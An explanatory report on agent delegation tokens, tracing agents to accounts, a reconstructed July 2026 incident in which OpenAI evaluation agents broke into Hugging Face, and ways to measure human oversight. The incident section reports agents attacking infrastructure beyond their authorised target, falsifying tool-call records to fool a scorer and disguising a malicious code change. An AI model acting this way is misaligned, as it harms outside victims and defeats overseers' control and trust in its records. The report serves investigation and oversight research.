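The standard does not require the server to issue tokens that contain both names. Exchanging a token also creates no lasting link between the old one and the new one, so cancelling the manager's token does not necessarily cancel the tokens derived from it. If the manager noticed a mistake and withdrew the request, an agent further down the chain might still be able to pay. This is a good reason to let tokens expire within minutes.

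Longer chains are a bigger problem. The standard lets a token list earlier actors, but *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard has no common rules for preserving or checking that list across several exchanges, so one company's software may keep the whole list while another's drops it.

The proposal gives each workflow an identifier that stays the same throughout. In the simpler versions, the authorisation server attests to the chain. In the stronger versions, every agent also signs its own step, so an auditor can check that a particular agent took part, provided someone kept the signatures. An agent joins the chain only when it calls the next agent, not when it receives a token. Companies can hide part of the chain from outsiders, which would let the purchasing company pay a supplier without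 revealing how its own systems work.

The proposal is an individual IETF draft, due to expire on December 17, 2026. Another individual draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), finds that existing specifications also lack a consistent way to represent these relationships across token types, or to mark whether an actor is a person or an agent. A buyer told that a product "supports OAuth delegation" should therefore ask to see a token from the end of a real delegation chain.

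### Authenticated delegation and NIST's project

Everyone inside a company can agree to trust the same authorisation server, but outsiders have no such arrangement. South and colleagues propose authenticated delegation, which would let an outside service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the person has given it the necessary permissions.

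The design uses three tokens. The user's identity token is the kind people already use to log in to one website through another. The agent's token contains a unique identifier and can describe the agent's abilities and limits. The delegation token links these two, describes what the agent may do, and sets an expiry time or a way to cancel the delegation. Because the user signs the delegation token, it is better evidence of a person's decision than a token that the company's server issued automatically, although the signature would prove less if the agent could use the signing key.

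People usually express permissions in ordinary language, which software cannot enforce reliably. South and colleagues suggest having a model translate them into exact rules, which the user then checks. They recommend basing these rules on resources, such as files, accounts and websites, because ordinary software can then block an action even when somebody has tricked the agent. For example, "be careful with new suppliers" could become "pay only accounts in the supplier database".

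The same method could cover a handover between agents. The second agent would restate its permissions as exact rules, and either the user or the first agent would approve and log them. In the licence case, the restatement might have revealed that the second agent interpreted its permissions as allowing payments to any account. But if the purchasing agent had approved the restatement, no person would have seen it.

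South and colleagues tested none of this, and they acknowledge several weaknesses. The translation may be wrong in ways a user overlooks, and an attacker may try to influence it. The company that verifies identities could also track which services each person's agent visits. Credentials that reveal only selected facts would reduce this tracking, but existing software supports them less well.

NIST has raised many of the same questions. In a draft concept paper published in February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how to handle authority that an agent exercises on someone's behalf, how to tie an agent's identity to a person's, and how to trace the agent's actions back to human authorisation. They listed OAuth and MCP among the standards a demonstration project might use. The paper received more than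 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

NIST's blog post *Back to the Future*, which draws on those responses, recommends giving agents their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of whoever operates them, and using narrowly limited, short-lived tokens instead of permanent keys. In November 2026, the project page of NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"), still invited comments and offered no finished guide. NIST has not issued guidelines on agent identity, so a company cannot yet show that it complies with them.

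The concept paper also limits the project, at least initially, to agents that companies run themselves. It leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, which are the ones a victim most needs to identify.

### When the agent belongs to somebody else

Suppose the fraudster in the licence case also used an AI agent to write the email about new bank details and answer the company's questions. The purchasing company would have the emails but wouldn't know who ran the agent. The company that hosts the fraudster's model would have an account name and the conversation, but no reason to single out that account. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls the task of linking an agent's behaviour to the responsible account agent attribution. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the link to OpenAI emerged only when the two companies' separate investigations connected.

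Existing tools do not solve this. Industry groups told NIST that websites' bot-detection systems mainly block automation and cannot confirm that an agent has a person's permission, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*. Police can follow payments and network records to a suspect, but Chocron and colleagues argue that this takes too long to repeat for every incident as the number of agents grows.

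They propose planting a signal that the agent will carry to its own model provider:

1. A victim reports the agent to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team. This body places one or more distinctive signals, called canaries, in something the agent will read.
2. The authorised body notes when the agent read them and sends the signals and a narrow time window to the model providers.
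3. Each provider searches its own logs from that window for sessions that contain enough of the signals.
4. The provider ranks the matching sessions and their accounts. It can then warn or suspend an account, or give information to the authorised body through a legal process.

The simplest canary is a unique string, such as an invented reference number in a reply to the fraudster's email. If the agent passes the email to its model, the number appears in the provider's logs. This works against operators who are not trying to hide, such as a company whose faulty agent floods a website with requests. A determined operator could rewrite incoming text before it reaches the model. For such cases, the researchers combine broader features, such as a message's topic, its tone and the writer's habits. The combination may be rare within a few minutes of traffic, even though each feature is common.

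The method works best while the agent is still active. If the company noticed the fraud six weeks later, it could plant a new signal only if the fraudster's agent still answered. It might instead ask providers to search their logs, if they still had them, for a distinctive sentence from one of its earlier emails.

Chocron and colleagues tested the idea on conversations, web pages and an agent that solved hacking challenges. They recovered every unique string they had planted in the conversations and in the servers' responses to the hacking agent. On web pages, some strings disappeared when software extracted the text. The table shows the results for the broader features, with five planted in each session and nobody trying to remove them. A match required four of the five for web pages and hacking challenges, and three for conversations.

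| Setting | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Hacking challenges | 96.4% | 3.6% |

Even the low error rates in the right-hand column can produce many false matches. If 10,000 conversations took place in the time window, a 1.5% error rate would produce about 150 false matches alongside the right one. With nine features planted and six required, the error rate fell to 0.2%, or about 20 false matches, but the search then found only 79% of the marked conversations. The search therefore provides leads for further investigation and could not identify a culprit alone.

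Performance in real use could be worse. A model had generated the conversations, and the error rate for hacking challenges came from only 150 sessions. In the web and hacking tests, the marked examples were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to find. Recovery fell, especially in conversations, when the researchers simulated operators who knew how the method worked. However, evading the method meant that the agents lost useful information or had to ignore much of their ordinary traffic.

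The method poses serious privacy risks because it connects anonymous behaviour to a customer account. Chocron and colleagues keep the search inside the provider, so the authorised body never sees unrelated conversations. They also expect providers to accept only authenticated requests with a legitimate basis, limit their number and record them. How well these measures protect customers depends on the rules about who may make a request. A government could use the same method to find a critic who lawfully runs an agent, and a false match could lead a provider to suspend an innocent customer.

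The protocol also depends on the providers' cooperation. The authorised body usually doesn't know which provider the agent uses, so it may have to ask several, and a provider that refuses or lies can make the search fail. Even an honest provider may have nothing to search if the customer has a zero-retention arrangement like the one OpenAI offers.

The protocol cannot trace agents that run on an operator's own hardware, because no outside provider receives their text. Chocron and colleagues argue that malicious operators often choose hosted models because these are easy to use and more capable. They cite an espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code against roughly thirty targets. But an operator who fears being traced has a reason to accept a weaker model.

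Even a correct match identifies an account, not a person. The account may belong to a company with hundreds of employees, or somebody may have stolen the account's key. It may belong to a business whose agent read a malicious web page and began attacking others. Investigators would then have to find out who at that business had asked the agent to do what, and on whose authority.

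## One incident reconstructed by three parties: OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation left their test environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, on an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol. It had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. For a week after the attack ended, neither company knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

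Three parties reconstructed the incident from different records. Hugging Face was the victim, and OpenAI operated the agents. The third party was a three-person team from METR, the outside evaluator, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation.

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main records | The agents' logs from an outside machine; its own platform logs | Security alerts, server logs, preserved files, transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts; more than 70,000 messages and files that agents sent each other |
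| Period covered | July 9–13 | April 20 to July 20 | Mostly July 7–13 |
| What it probably lacked | The agents' reasoning; events inside OpenAI | Most of Hugging Face's own logs | Direct access to OpenAI's systems; the main model itself |
| Published | July 16 and 27 | July 21 and August 26 | August 26 |

### How two investigations became one

OpenAI had warning signs well before Hugging Face was attacked. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

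| Date | Event | What people concluded at the time |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual network activity | Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run whose agents are using a shared server as a message board. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | A second alert follows an outage of that server | Responders find that agents had gained administrator access. They take the server offline and preserve its storage |
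| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking evaluations on a rebuilt server | |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and cuts off access on July 13 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | It does not know which model was behind it |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer | OpenAI wants to know whether the intrusion affected its own data |
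| July 19 | A third alert leads OpenAI to another ExploitGym run | Responders see no link to Hugging Face |
| July 20 | The two companies compare credentials | They are probably investigating the same incident |

The June 27 entry shows that someone at OpenAI had recognised the message board. But OpenAI reports that in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of it or its significance. The information was in the company's records but had not reached the people deciding whether to restart the evaluations.

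The link on July 20 came from files OpenAI had preserved from an account the agents had been using to store material at another company. The files included Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the intrusion. The software developer Simon Willison, who built a timeline from an OpenAI conference talk, notes that OpenAI learned of its own role through this request.

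Matching credentials alone would have been weak evidence, because the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and a second intruder could have found the same ones. But Hugging Face also reported finding the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account in its investigation, which made a coincidence very unlikely. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) had included neither detail. If it had, OpenAI might have found the connection on July 16 by searching its own records.

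### What Hugging Face recovered

Hugging Face followed its disclosure with a detailed technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. According to the timeline's summary, quoted at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agents had used an outside machine as a base for the attack. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that machine and matched them to its own platform logs. It recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters.

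The agents had encrypted much of their material. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the IT company noze, reports that a simple search of the logs found only 25% of the stolen secrets that were found after decryption. A company that relied on the simple search could have left the other three-quarters of the stolen passwords and keys in use.

Hugging Face used AI to read the logs, but the first models it tried refused; according to noze, these were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The work required submitting real attack commands, and the safety filters on commercial models could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. The company reports that it finished in hours what would usually take days, without sending stolen credentials to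 an outside provider.

METR had the same problem with OpenAI's model until OpenAI removed the filters for its investigation. Most attack victims could not count on such an arrangement, so Hugging Face's advice to choose and test a self-hosted model before an incident seems sound.

The recovered logs were good evidence of what happened on Hugging Face's systems but poor evidence of which agents were responsible. Hugging Face's summary refers to "the agent", while METR later estimated that about 700 agents took part. Many of them worked through the same outside machine, so the logs probably did not distinguish them clearly.

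### How METR's evidence grew

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits. The investigation's independence was limited because OpenAI chose the dates, agreed on the questions with the investigators, and could redact non-public information.

On the first visit, the team started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. It asked for more and received about 200 others, along with 1.2 million message board entries. Most of these entries were fragments of files, and together they made up the roughly 70,000 messages and files.

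On the second visit, the team randomly sampled messages and tried to find the agents that had written them. Of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, it could trace only three to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion, so they were likely to omit activity that nobody yet knew about.

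For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for the message board's location. Some duplicated earlier transcripts, so the combined total was about 1,300. The team discovered only then that agents had successfully falsified parts of their transcripts. If the investigation had ended after two visits, its report would have left this out.

### Testing whether the transcripts were complete

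METR then repeated the tracing test on 100 randomly chosen messages from the board, excluding files. It had an AI agent search every transcript for the action that wrote each message.

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action | 93 |
| Found the probable agent but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

In most of the six partial matches, the transcript had ended too early, or the agent's environment had reset and erased part of the record. METR concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind "well over 95%" of the board's activity, but only a bit over 90% of the activity itself. A separate estimate put the share of activity erased by resets at 3–4%.

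With a sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval is about 86–97% for the 93 exact matches and about 95–100% for the 99 matches to an agent. The sample is therefore consistent with METR's first conclusion but doesn't quite establish it.

The test could also miss an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board. It starts from messages on the board, and OpenAI had selected most of the transcripts because they mentioned the board. METR found agents exchanging information elsewhere and judged that this was a small share of the total, but it could look for such exchanges only in the transcripts it had. METR does not report comparing the transcripts with the 17,600 actions Hugging Face recovered. That comparison would have been a stronger test because Hugging Face had collected those records separately.

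### Rebuilding the missing times

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run, but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told METR that it could not restore the action times with the time and computing power available. Without them, nobody could tell which of two agents had made a discovery first.

METR estimated the times in three steps:

1. It found tool results that happened to contain the current time, for example because the agent had asked the computer for the date.
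2. It used these as fixed points.
3. It spread the actions between two fixed points evenly over the interval.

To test the method, METR hid one known time, estimated it from its neighbours and compared the two. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. However, the tests mainly covered cases where known times were plentiful.

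METR therefore also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. The ten that were fixed points were accurate to within a few seconds, and the ten estimated between fixed points were accurate to within a few minutes. This supports the overall order of events, but 20 actions are too few to reveal rare large errors. METR still found one apparent case of falsification dated before the message board existed. It suspects that the time or the order of the transcript was wrong, or that the case was not falsification.

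### Falsified tool calls

At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified tool calls, where the recorded command or result differed from what had happened. The agents falsified the calls to deceive an automated scorer, which they expected to read their transcripts and check whether they had solved their tasks in the permitted way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI was not using such a scorer.

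All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". METR found no transcript in which an agent had used falsified calls to hide a large part of its work. It argues that if agents had progressed to tampering that left no trace, it would also expect to see some cases of intermediate skill. The argument is reasonable but, as METR acknowledges, can't rule out a few successful cases. METR's search also missed some known examples, including one by the agent that started the message board, so the true share is probably above 7%.

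OpenAI's report seems to conflict with this finding. It states that none of the observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that OpenAI's graders or monitors see. But METR found falsified results in the transcripts OpenAI gave it, and believed a scorer would have used transcripts like these. OpenAI may be referring to different attempts or logs, but its report doesn't explain the discrepancy.

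The message board could have been altered too. OpenAI copied its contents on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted it. METR found that agents had tried to edit or delete messages, but it found none that had succeeded. It considers significant tampering unlikely but cannot rule it out, partly because it had no transcripts from the days just before OpenAI made the copy.

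### Errors by the AI investigators

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so three people could not have read them in six days. METR gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and METR could check only part of their work. It reports several kinds of error:

- One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a draft chart, and the team did not notice for some time.
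- Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.
- The software that sorted messages by topic could not reliably separate attempts to deceive the scorer from attempts to alter transcripts, so METR merged the two categories.
- The analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were investigating.

METR gives an example of the last problem. An agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The first analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked a second analysis agent to review the case, and that agent suggested the first might have exaggerated the problem, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

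There was also an unusual conflict of interest, because GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR did not catch the model lying, but isn't confident that it would have detected a lie. Hugging Face did not have this problem because it used another developer's model, although it did not know at the time which models to avoid.

The findings are therefore not equally reliable. The figure of about 1,200 agents on the message board is close to the number of transcripts that a simple text search returned, which anyone with the data could repeat. The figure of about 700 attackers is less reliable because it depends on an AI model's classification of what each agent was doing. METR's figures on the agents' motives are less reliable still, because it had no time to check the classifications carefully.

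### What the three accounts settle

The main sequence of events is well supported. METR's times, many of them estimated from the transcripts, closely match those in OpenAI's report.

| Event | METR | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials | July 10, about 09:40 | July 10, 09:41 |
| Hugging Face's servers first return internal data | July 11, about 04:40 | July 11, 04:38 |
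| Agents first run commands on those servers | July 11, about 16:00 | July 11, 16:07 |

The two accounts are not fully independent, since METR's transcripts came from OpenAI and METR relied on both companies' timelines for some technical details. But Hugging Face's separately collected records are also consistent. They contain 7,677 actions on July 11, about 44% of the total, and activity on the agents' message board peaked the same day.

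The accounts still differ on some details. METR describes the agent finding two working credentials on July 10, while OpenAI counts 14. Hugging Face's timeline, as summarised by noze, has commands running with full control on the outside machine from 04:01 on July 9. OpenAI dates the first commands there to 08:30 and the first confirmed full control to 11:34. Hugging Face had logs from the machine itself, so its earlier time may be more accurate. These differences hardly change the overall story, but they could matter in a dispute over when somebody should have noticed.

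Other details changed as evidence came in:

| Question | Earlier account | Later account |
|---|---|---|
| Which model was responsible? | Unknown (Hugging Face, July 16) | The internal research model for about 95% of the agents, GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5% (METR) |
| Which customer content did agents access? | Still under investigation (Hugging Face, July 16) | Five datasets that appear to be linked to hacking tests (Hugging Face, July 27) |
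| Did agents compromise Modal, the cloud company that hosted the outside machine? | Hugging Face's original wording left this unclear | No. They had misused a program run by one of Modal's customers |
| Could agents change Hugging Face's code? | Published software "verified clean" (Hugging Face, July 16) | They changed a private code repository and proposed a further change, which was never adopted (OpenAI) |

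Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face "quietly" made the Modal correction by editing its existing post. Anyone who relies on an incident report should therefore keep a dated copy.

The accounts in the last row do not contradict each other. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no unauthorised package release doesn't mean the agents lacked write access. Similarly, finding no sign of bulk copying in the reviewed logs doesn't prove that nothing left the company. According to noze, Hugging Face ruled out bulk copying from one internal database. OpenAI's report describes agents downloading four private code repositories.

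### What remains uncertain about cause and authority

The accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face and OpenAI both concluded that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test. METR thinks that most were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. It analyzed 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest and found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' runs. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or other agents' runs for about 30%.

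These classifications are uncertain, but another fact supports METR's view. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, but they lacked a way to make the answers look honestly obtained. Hugging Face could not have known this from its own logs, which contained the agents' actions but not their reasoning.

OpenAI has some evidence about the conditions that led to the attack. Its ExploitGym tests included 898 tasks, of which no model had solved 198, or 22%. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so agents given these tasks were apparently much more likely to look for another way to pass. After the incident, OpenAI also tested how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. This suggests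 the setup mattered a great deal, but OpenAI does not identify the model it tested.

Outsiders can't replay the incident because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the research model, and METR was unable to query it. By the standard of Sardianos and colleagues, the lack of replay rules out any causal claim. METR does not know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, about 01:30 on July 12, but it suspects that something outside the agents shut them down.

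OpenAI's researchers started the evaluation, so the originating request is clear. The evaluation's instructions limited each agent to attacking its assigned target in a specified way, so they did not authorise an attack on Hugging Face. Some agents recognised this, and one wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

The agents nevertheless built something that resembled a delegation chain. One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically. METR counted 19 agents with signing keys and 429 signed messages. The signatures did not authorize the instructions, because nobody in the chain had authority to give them.

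Legal responsibility is less clear. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were involved. Schneier has asked why the authorities are not charging OpenAI under the main US law against computer intrusion.

Outsiders depend almost entirely on OpenAI's own account of human oversight. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards and investigation. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response, but its report does not describe what information the on-call staff had on June 27 when they advised against stopping the run, or who could overrule them.

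## Showing that human oversight worked

The advice that OpenAI's on-call staff gave on June 27 shows that people were involved, but not whether they could have recognised the problem. The same is true of the purchasing company's record of its clerk's four-second approval.

### Three kinds of oversight

When each action needs approval, the software holds the tool call until a person allows it, as it did for the clerk. Under supervision, the agent acts without waiting for approval while a person watches and can pause, correct or stop it. In a later review, a person examines the finished work and corrects or reverses it where that is still possible.

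Products often combine these. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences and required the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. It declined some high-risk tasks.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, also counts work done before the agent starts as oversight, such as setting limits and drafting a plan together. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a plan cannot catch an error that appears only in the details of a later tool call. If the manager had approved a plan to "renew the licences with the usual supplier", the plan would not have included the account number.

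The same paper argues that an agent that asks for approval only after an irreversible action has notified people without giving them control. A review on the evening of the licence payment would be a real safeguard if the bank could still recall the money. Otherwise it could only help prevent the next fraud.

Supervision is also harder to prove than approval. Each approval leaves a record, but a supervisor may leave one only when intervening. The log can therefore be empty whether the supervisor watched closely and found nothing to correct or was not watching at all.

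### "A named person approved it, so it was overseen"

The purchasing company will probably start with the approval record, which names the clerk. To get from there to oversight, it needs five further premises:

1. **The clerk saw what mattered.** The screen may have displayed only the supplier's name and the amount. Shi and DiFranzo give a similar example, in which a log records a travel booking but the traveller never saw the final fare or the cancellation terms.
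2. **The clerk understood it.** A new account number looks like any other unless the clerk remembers the old one or the screen displays both.
3. **The clerk had time.** Four seconds is enough to read an amount but not to phone the supplier. The clerk might have checked the account before the request appeared, but the company would need a record of that.
4. **The clerk could refuse.** The screen may have had a "refuse" button that nobody dared to use because managers complained about late renewals.
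5. **The clerk would have refused a bad action.** This is a claim about how the clerk behaves across many cases.

Records and interviews could settle the first four. The fifth was false for this payment, since the action was bad and the clerk approved it. But one miss doesn't prove the control was useless, because even a reviewer who catches 95% of frauds will approve some. The company has to show how often its reviewers catch bad payments across many cases.

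### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks what a company might offer, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it supports | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A policy or organisation chart | The company intended somebody to oversee the agent | Nobody may have done it |
| A named, trained reviewer with power to refuse | Somebody was in a position to oversee it | The reviewer may have had hundreds of requests a day |
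| Records of what the screen showed and what the reviewer decided | The reviewer had the information and responded | The reviewer may not have read it |
| Refusals, escalations and stops | The reviewer sometimes used the power to intervene | The refusals may all concern trivial faults, such as missing order numbers |
| Measured detection of known errors | How often reviewers catch errors of that kind | Real errors may be harder to spot |

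Many companies have only the evidence in the first row. Sharma's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* draws on assessments of about a dozen organisations and reports that teams often offer an organisation chart as proof of oversight. Sharma would ask instead for the reviewer's name and authority, the events that should trigger an intervention, the escalation route and a record of what happened. Article 26 of the EU AI Act also requires companies using high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent people.

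Companies can miss the second row even after improving their logging. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that spent about 32 person-hours setting up tracing for its AI workflows. Its developers could then follow what the AI had done, but the logs identified only the organisation using the system, not the person overseeing it.

For the third row, *Agentic process evidence* (2026) cites a requirement from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security standards, that audit logs include the approver's identity, the time, the action's parameters and the outcome. These details would not show whether the clerk's screen displayed the account number. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) makes the general point that a record can satisfy the letter of a logging rule and still fail as evidence of oversight, because it cannot be used to answer the question in dispute.

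### Why a high approval rate is ambiguous

The fourth row includes refusals, but approval rates alone may not show how carefully people review requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the earlier 93%. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but thinks so high a rate suggests that many users approve by reflex. Users do push back on some requests, and rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, but they may reject a plan because they prefer a different design rather than for safety reasons.

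Suppose three clerks each receive 1,000 payment requests, 10 of which are fraudulent:

| Clerk | Refusals | Approval rate | Frauds caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every request and makes no mistakes | 10 | 99% | 10 |
| Refuses ten requests at random | 10 | 99% | Probably none |
| Approves everything | 0 | 100% | 0 |

A clerk who refuses requests at random can have the same approval rate as the best clerk. The rate can also rise for good reasons, such as when the agent improves or a filter removes bad requests before the clerk receives them.

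The rate also covers only the requests that people see. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. Those users may still be supervising the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users both turned on automatic approval and interrupted the agent more often. Their approval records alone would make them look less careful than they were.

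### Measuring detection with a seeded test

A seeded test measures detection directly by placing known errors among real cases. For the purchasing company, it could work like this:

1. Testers prepare payment requests with known errors, such as a changed account number or a duplicate invoice.
2. They mix these with real requests without telling the reviewers which are which.
3. Software blocks the planted payments even if a reviewer approves them.
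4. The testers count how many the reviewers refused or escalated.

If the reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, their detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 81% by Wilson's method. Catching 140 of 200 would give the same rate with an interval of about 63% to 76%. The company should also report how many genuine payments the reviewers refused, because a reviewer who refuses every payment has a detection rate of 100%.

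The 70% is an average across reviewers. If five people each received ten of the planted errors, the clerk in the licence case might have caught only three. Each person's results also tend to be similar, so the interval probably understates the uncertainty.

Reviewers may be more alert during the test than in ordinary work, for example if one test request in twenty contains a planted error but only one real request in ten thousand is fraudulent. A test in October is also weak evidence about a payment made in March, especially if the company retrained its reviewers after the fraud. The test covers only the kinds of error that the testers thought of, which is one reason an outside auditor may want to choose the cases.

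### Experiments with people overseeing agents

Anthropic has published what amounts to a large seeded test. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

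The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it used the result to justify replacing these prompts with an automated check. But even if real users caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss nearly half.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) studied more careful work. Thirty-six people each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed visible checks, and in two it had a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks but violated a requirement. The instructions warned participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

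Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Likewise, if the clerk tells investigators "I always check the account", the clerk may believe it and be wrong.

The researchers distinguish perceived oversight (how carefully people think they checked), behavioural oversight (what they observably did to check) and effective oversight (whether they found and fixed the defect). Some behaviours were associated with effective oversight. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time probably went on fixing the code. They also spent 62% of their time on the successful tasks not typing, compared with 43% on the unsuccessful ones. A company that measures reviewers'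 diligence by their clicks and keystrokes could therefore give the highest scores to less effective reviewers.

Python beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced Python programmers fixed 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Success also ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so a company could greatly change its result in a seeded test by choosing which errors to plant.

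A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They caught half of the silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence that the effect fades quickly.

Both studies used programming. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Yan compared three designs:

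| Design | Permission prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| A model allows some actions and asks about the rest | 10 | 53.9% |
| The person sets rules beforehand: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The rules did worst mainly because people avoided committing themselves. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the rules sent back to them. Not every approval was a lapse, since someone might want the lounge pass. But participants reported a high sense of control in all three designs, which is another reason not to accept a reviewer's sense of control as evidence of oversight. People who approved every action spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18, or about eight seconds each, so the clerk's four seconds may not be unusual.

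### Automation bias

One explanation for these misses is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. Most experiments on it study automated advice rather than agents, and many come from medicine.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The AI was simulated, and few products on sale would be wrong so often.

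More recent experiments found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 AI-assisted assessments of tissue samples. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 assessments, about 7%, and correct advice led them to fix a mistake in 29. Time pressure did not make reversals of correct judgements more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials, and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice.

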